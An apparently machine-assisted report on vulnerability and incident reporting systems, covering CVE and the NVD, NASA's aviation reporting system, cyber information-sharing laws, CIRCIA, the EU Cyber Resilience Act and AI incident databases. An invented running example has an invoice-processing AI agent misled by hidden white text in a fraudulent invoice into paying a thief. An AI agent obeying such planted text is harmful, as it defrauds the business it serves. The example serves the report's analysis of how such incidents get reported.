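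CISA was cautious too. Lindsey Cerkovnik, whose office helped oversee CVE, told the August conference that legal recognition would help but that overly detailed rules could stop the programme from adapting to AI. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that she was leaving the agency and would start a new job in November.

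On 29 June, Beardsley wrote, the House Rules Committee cleared a package of amendments that included the CVE amendment, but the next day the House voted down the rule for debating the bill. Government Executive reported in August that the committee had not selected the amendment for the floor, so the full House never voted on it. The Senate's version of the bill did not mention CVE either, so negotiators had no text on the programme to reconcile.

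### Ten thousand records a month

*CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by 18 September, and that the website CVEForecast.org projected 96,000 for the full year. About 20,000 of the 67,000 had appeared by the end of April, so the pace had since doubled from roughly 5,000 a month to 10,000. If that pace held, the year's total would pass 100,000.

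AI is a large part of the reason for the rising volume. Russel Van Tuyl of the security company SpecterOps told Mascellino that advanced models help researchers find and confirm chains of exploitable flaws faster. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) also attributes the rise to AI-assisted research, and links to a report that Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws in its October update alone. But the list was already growing fast before these tools worked well. Submissions to the NVD rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The number of CNAs also roughly doubled between 2022 and 2026, and more CNAs will produce more records even if the software is no worse.

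The programme's most basic rule is that each vulnerability gets its own ID. In August 2026 the Board discussed a CNA that had put several vulnerabilities into one record, citing volume and efficiency. This saves the CNA time, but a customer's scanner may then be unable to tell which of the vulnerabilities a machine still has. Besides tightening the rule, the CVE Program decided in September to draw up escalating penalties for CNAs that break its rules, from a notice to possible removal.

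The programme is also running a pilot that lets selected AI companies, including some responsible for the surge in volume, assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities they discover with their own models. These companies no longer have to wait for another organisation to assign the IDs, but two models can easily find the same bug in the same week. When the Board reviewed the pilot on 19 August, the CVE Program set up a small group to look at duplicates, credit and the limits of each CNA's scope.

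No administrator can act on a list of 100,000 vulnerabilities, even a perfectly numbered one. This worried Cerkovnik more than whether CVE itself could grow. A CISA directive of June 2026 requires federal agencies to weigh several factors when they set patching deadlines, so that the worst flaws get attention within days and some minor ones wait for the next major upgrade. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating work on vulnerabilities found with AI. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports experts saying that the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

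### The NVD's backlog

The NVD fell behind well before the surge of 2026. Its computers copy a new CVE Record within about an hour of publication (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*), but human analysts do the rest of the work. In early 2024 NIST cut back this analysis sharply, and unprocessed records piled up. In April 2025 it set aside part of the backlog by deferring work on vulnerabilities from before 2018.

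Deferring old vulnerabilities is a sensible way to save work, but attackers still use some of them, and deferral doesn't reduce the number of new ones. On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD now that AI is changing the work, with comments due by 13 October. The request may lead to a better system, but it did not add any analysts.

A missing standard product identifier does more harm than a missing severity score, because scanning software needs the identifier to find the vulnerability at all. Suppose the vendor of the invented invoice agent publishes a CVE Record for "our invoice assistant, release 4.2". The wholesaler's bookkeeper would recognise the product, but her company's scanner compares standard identifiers. If neither the vendor nor an NVD analyst has supplied one, the scanner finds no match and raises no alarm, which looks to the bookkeeper the same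 as having no vulnerability.

### CISA's "Quality Era" and its critics

In late September 2026 CISA published a white paper, *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, calling for the programme to move from a period of growth to one of better data. The paper divides quality into governance, participation, technical infrastructure and the content of the records. For each it suggests measures, such as how fast the programme makes decisions, how many CNAs are active, how often the systems go down, and how many records need correction after publication. Mascellino notes that it sets no targets or deadlines.

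Specialists who spoke to Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, mostly agreed with the plan's aims. "I also support the flag, motherhood and apple pie," said Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers. But he objected that nothing in CISA's paper would fix what he considers CVE's most important problem, the large and growing share of new records with no machine-readable product identifier. Alrich has a stake in the matter, since his group is developing one such identifier for commercial software. The omission is still odd in a paper about quality, because scanning depends heavily on those identifiers.

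Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a vulnerability intelligence company, objected that CISA could already calculate many of the proposed measures but doesn't publish the results. This is a serious weakness, because without figures for 2026, nobody outside the programme will be able to tell in 2028 whether the records have improved. Condon also wanted CISA to explain why it had picked these measures rather than merely the easiest ones. The CVE Consumer Working Group, made up of people who use CVE data, has begun to address that question. Its draft *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* starts with the tasks that security staff perform, lists the information each task needs, and then defines a measure for each way that information can be inadequate.

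### Funding, bottlenecks and incentives

If CISA's account of April 2025 is correct, a bigger budget would not have prevented the scare. The programme, which users worldwide relied on without paying, depended on one agency signing one document in time. The new contract seems to have removed the deadline, but the programme still has only one funder. A backup helps only if it can keep working when CVE stops. Of the alternatives, GCVE comes closest to this because its members can issue numbers independently.

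CVE and the NVD also allow a rough comparison of distributed and centralised work. More than 530 organisations (CNAs) now assign CVE IDs, and together they doubled their output within a year. The NVD relies on one agency's analysts, who fell behind. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NVD, because writing a basic record takes less effort than analysing one, and some CNAs have kept up by bundling vulnerabilities or leaving out identifiers.

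CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) have little incentive to write thorough records because they do the work and other people get most of the benefit. The same imbalance discourages companies from publishing incident reports. The programme has few ways to correct this. It would struggle to expel a large CNA, because much of that CNA's work could fall to MITRE, the CNA of last resort. Badly chosen measures could make the records worse. For example, if CNAs were judged on how many corrections they made after publication, a CNA could lower its count by leaving mistakes uncorrected instead of writing better records. It would be harder to game a test in which outsiders sampled a CNA's records and checked whether an ordinary scanner could use them to find the affected product.

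## Confidential reporting under legal protection in aviation and cybersecurity

A researcher can find a software vulnerability and get a CVE Record for it without the vendor's help. Incidents are harder to learn about because the best account usually comes from the person who made the mistake or the company that suffered the loss, and either may prefer to keep quiet. American aviation has spent 50 years persuading such people to report what happened. In cybersecurity, governments first tried to make it safer for companies to share information about incidents, and have more recently begun to require it.

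### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. *ASRS*, a NASA paper subtitled "The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems", recounts that the United crew reported the incident through their company's new programme and United warned its other pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at TWA.

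The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the next spring. It soon recognised that few pilots would volunteer their mistakes to an agency that fines them and suspends their licences, so it asked NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, funded mostly by the FAA. To keep the system independent, NASA doesn't let ASRS analysts or managers work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

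### How NASA handles a report

Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else can file. They put their name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form and describe the event below it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If several people have described the same event, the analysts combine their reports.
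2. An analyst may telephone the filer with questions. An anonymous tip line couldn't do this, and it is the main reason the form asks for a name.
3. The analysts remove everything that could identify the filer or anyone else involved. They return the strip to the filer as a receipt and keep no copy.
4. Reports chosen for closer analysis go into a database that anyone can search, and NASA destroys the originals.

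After the last step, NASA has no name to reveal to anyone. The FAA circular that sets out the rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

When a report describes a continuing danger, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. In 2023, for example, NASA sent an alert about two charts that showed aircraft circling in different directions near a navigation beacon, and the FAA arranged a correction. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert.

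### What the filer is spared

The FAA promises not to use ASRS reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. But it may learn about a violation in some other way, perhaps from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong height. In that case the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
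- it involved no crime or accident and did not suggest that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has a good reason to report it promptly, before finding out whether anyone else noticed. The benefit is limited because the finding of a violation can still stand, and the waiver binds only the FAA, so a passenger can still sue.

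Even so, some regulators thought it was too generous. In the late 1970s, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond proposed cutting back what he called blanket immunity because the agency believed it could no longer enforce its rules properly. Pilots and others in aviation objected at once, and Bond softened the proposal.

ASRS does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one anyway, NASA passes on the report with the filer's name attached. Accident reports go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and reports of crimes go to the FAA and the Justice Department. This stops people from using ASRS to hide the worst events. ASRS therefore collects mainly reports of near-misses and hazards, while other investigators handle serious harm.

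### Fifty years of reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most reports now come through airlines rather than directly from the people involved. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, estimates that airlines forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports ASRS receives each year, or 85%.

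The forwarded reports are first submitted to programmes that airlines run for their own staff, often with a similar promise of limited immunity from the FAA. *ASRS* warns that staff may be less frank in a company programme, that the company may suppress embarrassing information, and that the lessons may never reach other airlines. Forwarding the reports solves only the last problem.

The system is cheap, but its benefits are harder to measure. NASA puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, and says ASRS contributed to several important reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. But this is NASA's assessment of its own programme, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable".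 Flying also became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. The best evidence for ASRS is therefore a long list of specific fixes, such as the corrected chart, rather than a measured fall in crashes.

When NASA asked for public comments on ASRS in 2025, it received 640, overwhelmingly favourable. One called ASRS "probably the most important aviation safety advance since seat belts". People who comment on a reporting system are likely to use it, so the comments are better evidence that users trust ASRS than that it saves lives.

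The reports are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. The FAA advises users not to draw trends from the database, for several reasons. Nobody checks most of the accounts, and flight recorders show that even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people have never heard of ASRS, and others file mainly to reduce their own blame, though the FAA says this motive is becoming rarer as people gain confidence in the programme.

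AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* quotes NASA calling 2023 a "banner year" for reports and a good sign about the industry. More reports might mean that people trust the system more, but they might also mean more flights, more airlines forwarding their files or more danger. NASA's own figures also show that 2023 was not a record, with 106,087 reports compared with 107,879 in 2019. Reports fell sharply in between, when the pandemic grounded aircraft.

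### Sharing among companies: ISACs and the Traffic Light Protocol

ASRS protects individuals from losing their licence or paying a fine. A company that reports a cyberattack risks lawsuits from customers, questions from regulators and rivals exploiting the news. Many companies that share anyway do so through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for one industry. The US government called for such centres in 1998, and financial companies opened one the following year. Others now serve hospitals, electricity companies and many other industries.

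A member that suffers an attack describes it to the centre's analysts, who can remove the member's name, compare the attack with other members' reports and send everyone a warning. Outsiders can't read most of these reports and warnings, so companies have some reason to join rather than wait for others to publish. Sharing is normally voluntary, so a member can still read the warnings without reporting anything itself.

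The electricity ISAC faced the same problem the FAA once had, because its parent, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, also enforces reliability standards on the ISAC's members. The corporation therefore separates the centre's work from enforcement. This is a weaker arrangement than having NASA collect reports for the FAA, because members have to trust a separation within one organisation.

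Members also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels, to show how widely a warning may be shared. A British government security centre devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an association of response teams, now maintains it along with CVSS. Information marked RED is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share AMBER information with people who need it in their organisation and among its clients, but must keep AMBER+STRICT information within the organisation. They may share GREEN information with their wider community but not publicly, and CLEAR information with anyone.

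In the invented case of the invoice agent, the vendor could describe the hidden white text in a message marked GREEN and put the wholesaler's name and loss in another marked RED. The two hundred companies that sell similar agents could then repair their software without learning who was robbed. A recipient who leaks a RED message may lose the group's trust, but the labels are only a convention and won't stop a court from ordering someone to hand the message over.

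### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress dealt with some of the legal risks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which unhelpfully has the same initials as CISA, the agency. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's internet address or method, and "defensive measures" against attacks. Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. In return it gets several protections:

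| Risk to the company | Protection under the 2015 Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing or receipt of indicators under the Act | Customers can still sue over the breach itself; sharing with the government generally has to go through a Homeland Security channel |
| Antitrust law | Competitors may exchange indicators and help one another against attacks | Price-fixing and other collusion remain illegal |
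| Public-records requests | Federal and state agencies may not release shared indicators under freedom-of-information laws | Covers what governments hold, not what other companies do with it |
| Loss of privilege | Giving indicators to the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection | Does not extend to indicators given to another company |
| Regulators | Agencies may not use shared indicators to take enforcement action over a company's lawful activities | Agencies may use them when they write new security rules |

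The Act suits technical evidence better than people's accounts of their own mistakes. The hidden line in the fraudster's invoice would clearly be an indicator. The bookkeeper's explanation of who decided to let one agent both change bank details and release money, and why, is much harder to fit under the definition, although ASRS analysts would telephone to ask for that explanation.

The protections have also become unreliable. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. It has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act to 19 March 2027.

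Few people seem to oppose the sharing itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want to attach a renewal through 2035 to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They have also told Congress that threats from AI make renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Paul is leaving the chair, and Democrats take over the committee in January.

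Under the Act's terms, anything companies shared while it was in force stays protected after a lapse. But a lapse means a company's lawyers can't promise that sharing will be safe next month, which is a poor basis for a standing arrangement with competitors.

### CIRCIA: a duty waiting for its rule

In 2022, after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline, Congress decided that voluntary reports did not give the government enough information and passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act will require organisations that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

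More than four years later, nobody has to report yet, because the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA missed the legal deadline for writing it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule there on 1 October, and Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that it was still awaiting review on 10 November. Important details, including exactly who must report, remain undecided. Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its voluntary form to collect more detail about attackers' techniques.

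CIRCIA's protections are stronger than those of the 2015 Act. Reports are exempt from public-records requests, and filing one does not waive privilege. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report. Regulators may not punish a company using information they have only from its report, unless they accept reports to CISA in place of reports made to them. Most unusually, the other side in a lawsuit cannot obtain the report, or drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it, through discovery or use them as evidence. Most physicians in the survey that Wei and Heim cite wanted this kind of protection.

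A company that doesn't report an incident loses much of this protection. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an incident, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass the subpoenaed information to regulators or prosecutors, who can use it against the company. The 10-day limit in ASRS creates a similar but milder incentive to report, since a pilot who waits to see whether the FAA noticed may lose the waiver.

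Neither scheme protects the underlying facts. Patients who sue a hacked hospital can still demand its server logs and internal emails because those records existed before its CIRCIA report, just as the FAA can pursue a pilot using radar evidence. This limit prevents a company from shielding damaging evidence by attaching it to a report, but a cautious lawyer may still advise staff to write down as little as possible before the company files one.

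### The Cyber Resilience Act: reports that can reach the enforcer

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers, rather than victims, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines.

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor is German and the theft happens in March 2027. The bookkeeper writes to the vendor on 19 March, and the vendor confirms that day that a thief has exploited its software. It must send an early warning by 20 March and a fuller notification, with a first assessment, by 22 March. The corrected version ships on 2 April, so the final report is due 14 days later, on 16 April. For a severe incident, the final report would be due within a month of the 72-hour notification. The wholesaler, as the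 victim, would not have to report anything.

The vendor files once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to Germany's national response team and to ENISA at the same time, and the German team passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances, the team may delay sharing the report on cybersecurity grounds. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty to report also covers products that manufacturers no longer support, although they don't have to search their old products for problems.

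In Article 17 of the Act, the European Union (2024) promises manufacturers only that the "mere act of notification" will not bring "increased liability", which is much less protection than CIRCIA offers. The national teams also pass some of the information to the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act, so a report can reach officials who might penalise the company. In 1975 the FAA turned to NASA to keep aviation reports away from its own enforcement officials.

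The arrangement can work in the EU because it relies on penalties rather than goodwill. From December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, authorities will be able to fine a manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to file on time, but little reason to volunteer more than the form requires. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* notes that anyone may also use the platform to report voluntarily, but the Act offers voluntary reporters no protection comparable to the pilot's waiver.

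Of the schemes described here, only ASRS routinely publishes individual reports, which NASA can do because it removes the names first.

| Scheme | Duty | Protection for the filer | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Voluntary; 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Names removed; no enforcement use; fine or suspension waived for inadvertent violations; accidents and crimes excluded | Anyone, for selected reports without names |
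| ISACs | Normally voluntary | Confidentiality among members; Traffic Light Protocol labels, which have no legal force of their own | Members, within the limits of each label |
| 2015 Act | Voluntary | Shields against lawsuits, antitrust claims, public-records requests, loss of privilege and some regulatory use; expires 11 December 2026 unless renewed | Companies and agencies that receive the indicators |
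| CIRCIA | Mandatory once the final rule takes effect: 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments | No lawsuits over filing; report barred from discovery and evidence; limits on regulators; public-records exemption | CISA and other federal agencies; the public gets anonymised summaries |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mandatory since 11 September 2026: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Filing alone does not increase liability | National response teams and ENISA; enforcement authorities get some information; manufacturers must inform affected users |

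## The AI Incident Database and other public collections of AI harms

The main public collections of AI incidents draw mostly on press reports. They contain very few accounts from people reporting their own mistakes, as pilots do to NASA. A failure can therefore be recorded without the company's cooperation, but the record seldom contains more than a reporter could find out.

### From Google searches to numbered incidents

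Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that the aviation and nuclear power industries were learning from systematic records of their failures while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. CVE was another model for the database, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

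The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor built it with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and later helped found the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it. According to the database's own history, the compilers gathered one early batch of entries by searching Google, opening promising links from the first three pages of results, and leaving out anything hypothetical or academic. Unlike aviation, AI had no settled definition of an incident, so editors have added rules as hard cases came up.

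By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's front page had reached 1828. The true total is probably a little lower, because editors retire duplicate numbers. The list is growing faster. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, records 101 new numbers for August to October 2025. The database added 148 from May to July 2026 and at least 210 more by mid-November.

### How a press report becomes an incident

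Anyone can submit a report by filling in a form with the web address, title, author, dates and full text of a published source. In the database, a "report" is that published source, and an "incident" is the numbered entry that editors write about the event. One incident can have dozens of reports. The bookkeeper in the invented invoice case would need to submit something public rather than tell the editors her story directly, though they will accept a first-hand social media post when there is no better evidence.

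Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask about a submission:

- Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
- Can the source establish that an AI system was involved?
- Did the AI help to cause the harm?
- Did the event harm someone or something, or nearly do so?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

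An event fails the test for causation if the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. For example, a company's leak of employee data gathered to train a model fails the test if ordinary access controls were at fault. The harm must be more than an inconvenience, but it doesn't have to be severe. A chatbot outage would qualify if it interrupted emergency care, but not if it only annoyed users, even thousands of them.

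A near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is an incident if a worker cuts the power to a flailing robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The same rule would probably exclude a fraudulent payment caught by an invoice agent's own safeguards.

Editors don't investigate whether the allegations are true, so they signal uncertainty by using "reportedly" or "purportedly" in many titles. They also rewrite headlines for readers who don't know the story. For example, Slovenia's medical chamber published a notice about "the end" of a named doctor's "identity", which the editors retitled "Purportedly AI-Altered Video Reportedly Falsely Portrayed a Slovenian Surgeon Endorsing Detoxil Water".

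### Incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the filing as Incident 1558, one of 19 new entries about AI errors in court papers, journalism and other formal records.

The filing is what made this an incident. If a lawyer finds a false quotation in a private draft, editors treat it as a product error or at most an issue. Once the firm files the document, the court and the other parties have to deal with the mistake. Atherton and McGregor use the case as a running example, and their rules produce an entry along these lines:

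| Field | Entry | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 April 2026 | Use the date of the harmful event, not of the news story |
| Title | "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors" | Drop "reportedly" once the firm admits the event or a court confirms it |
| Deployer (who used the AI) | Sullivan & Cromwell; law firms | Give the name and a general class, so that users can find similar cases |
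| Developer (who built it) | Blank unless a source names the tool | Never guess from a firm's clients or from which product is popular |
| Harmed parties | Parties in the Prince Global case; parties to legal proceedings | Tag only those whom the sources show to have been affected |
| System | AI-assisted legal drafting systems | Use a general class when nobody has named the product |

Before creating a new incident number, the editor has to search the list for the same event under other names. If a newspaper covers the motion a month later, or the judge penalises the firm, the editor files the new document under incident 1558 as another report or as a response, rather than creating a second incident.

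Editors do this matching by hand, and sources often disagree about details. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Incident 2, in which a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported 54 workers treated and another reported 24 sent to hospital. Using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, Russo and colleagues tested software that ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles a new report. The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98% of the test reports, compared with 58% for a standard keyword search. The experiment did not test whether the software could recognise a new event, which editors also have to do, because every test report belonged to an incident already on the list.

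### Issues and variants

In the database's first two years, its editors received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. None described a known misidentification, so there was no event to record, but rejecting the reports would have kept a serious concern out of the database. McGregor and colleagues used this case to argue for recording such concerns separately, as "issues". Issues also include demonstrations that a few marks on a street sign can fool image-recognition software, as long as nobody has exploited the weakness on a real road. The editors plan to align the category with the OECD's term "hazard".

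Their other proposal, filing repeats as "variants" of the first incident, has been harder to apply. The entries for May to July include at least seven other court filings or rulings with suspected AI errors, among them a brief from the law firm Boies Schiller. Several of these look like repeats of the same failure, but a variant must involve the same AI system, and law firms often don't reveal which tool they used. Editors therefore usually give each case its own number and link the cases as related.

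McGregor and colleagues also proposed an identifier format that covers incident variants and other databases. For example, "AIID:1558.2" would mean the second variant of incident 1558 in the AIID's list, and a national regulator could replace "AIID" with its own prefix. GCVE later adopted a similar idea for vulnerabilities. The prefix has had little use so far. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the hoped-for network of company and government databases had not materialised, which he attributes partly to companies' fear of creating evidence for lawsuits. More than 500 organisations write CVE records, while the AIID still depends on a small group of editors.

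### AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor

AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") is the collection most like the AIID. It also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but it is broader because it includes controversies. Its entries include Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures and OpenAI using YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Other collections would count these events as incidents only if their definitions cover possible copyright infringement.

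Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared AIAAIC and the AIID by downloading their data and submitting an incident to each. On 5 May 2024 AIAAIC had 905 incidents and the AIID had 657. Only six fields matched: incident number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AIID names the people or groups harmed, which AIAAIC does not do in the same way. AIAAIC records the country, industry and purpose of the system, which were missing from the AIID's basic fields. Merging the two databases would not show which patients AI had harmed in which countries. AIAAIC also restricted its data on harm to premium members, so outsiders could not check how it had classified harms.

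The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group articles from a commercial collection of world news by event and label each event an incident or a hazard. In 2024 the monitor did not take submissions from the public. It had about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times the AIID's total. The OECD page had shown about 18,100 in early October, so the monitor grew by roughly 175 entries a week, compared with about 14 a week for the AIID between August and mid-November.

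In 2023, the OECD defined an incident as an event in which the development or use of AI harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor publishes AI-written reasons for its labels. It labelled an article about the potential use of AI for espionage, deepfakes and cyberattacks a hazard, because the harms were plausible but none had occurred (OECD's monitor, September 2026). An editor at the AIID would probably have filed the same article as an issue or left it out, since it described no specific event.

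In another case the monitor's software labelled an account of job losses "unverified and anonymous" but still classed it as an incident, because it linked an AI system to actual harm (OECD's monitor, July 2026). The AIID also accepts allegations, but its editors have to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The two collections therefore differ in size partly because their standards differ, and not only because software works quickly.

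| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, mostly news, that anyone may submit | Public reports that anyone may submit | News articles gathered automatically |
| Who classifies | Editors | Reviewers | Software |
| What it covers | Harms and near harms; issues kept separately | Incidents and controversies | Incidents and hazards |
| Fields include | Harmed parties, developer, deployer, system | Country, sector, purpose, developer, deployer | Country, industry, AI principle affected |
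| Count | Numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | 905 (May 2024) | About 19,565 (December 2026) |

The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025 to make such collections easier to combine. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, and governments can adapt it to their own laws. McGregor says that it builds on the AIID's work and that it prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to begin drafting their own incident standards. A shared form would fix the mismatch between fields that Agarwal and Nene found, but reports would still lack any facts that the person filling in the form doesn't have.

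### What researchers have learned from the entries

Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AIID or have built tools for it, searched more than 750 incidents for cases where their own rules were hard to apply. Because they deliberately chose difficult cases, their study shows what the problems are but not how common they are.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component came into use. The harm continued long after the accusations, and some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could record the scandal as a single incident or as one incident per family. Other systems repeat the same failure so often that nobody can list every case.

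Harm to society is harder to identify than harm to individuals. Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database covers a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the 2020 US result. The recommendations may not have harmed any single viewer, but the database's editors recorded the incident because of the possible effect on public debate.

The last problem is missing facts. Outsiders rarely learn which version of a model was running, and even the developer may have lost the logs or never kept them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting would not remove this uncertainty. They recommend recording the uncertainty, as one of the AIID's classification schemes does by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Another scheme, from Georgetown University, focuses on types of harm. Its designers repeatedly revised its definitions,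 but people classifying the same incidents still disagreed.

*From Incidents to Insights* used the database to study what happens after a failure. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer, hoping to get technical details that journalists lack. By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five were the kind of official response they wanted. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. None of the five explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

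The study also found that identifying those responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and used the AI made up about 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 cases with a tagged response. Incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the cases with a tagged response, or 14 incidents. This small number weakens the comparison, and so does the kind of response counted. Unidentified developers and deployers can't issue statements, so the tagged reports in those 14 cases describe the reactions of victims, schools and legislators.

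Individual cases are more informative. In 2023 students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Twenty-one tagged reports describe how parents organised, police investigated, one student lobbied in Washington, and politicians promised new laws. A researcher can learn a good deal from these reports about how a town and a state reacted to deepfakes, but an engineer would learn almost nothing about the software.

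### Why the counts are not rates

In Agarwal and Nene's data, 39 AIID incidents involved Tesla as deployer and 12 involved Cruise, a robotaxi company. Nobody can conclude from this that Cruise was safer, because the database doesn't record how far each company's cars drove. The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

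Comparing the safety of AI systems requires the rate of harm per use, but an incident database shows only the number of reported incidents. Suppose one taxi service makes a million trips and harms people on 20 of them, and the press covers half of these. A smaller service makes 10,000 trips and harms people on 5, and the press covers 2. The database would have ten entries for the larger service and two for the smaller, even though a trip with the smaller service is 25 times as likely to harm someone.

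The OECD's monitor provides a rough denominator by showing incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen even as incidents seem to get more attention. Because it compares one kind of news with another, the share falls if journalists write more about AI investment, even if AI is doing just as much damage as before.

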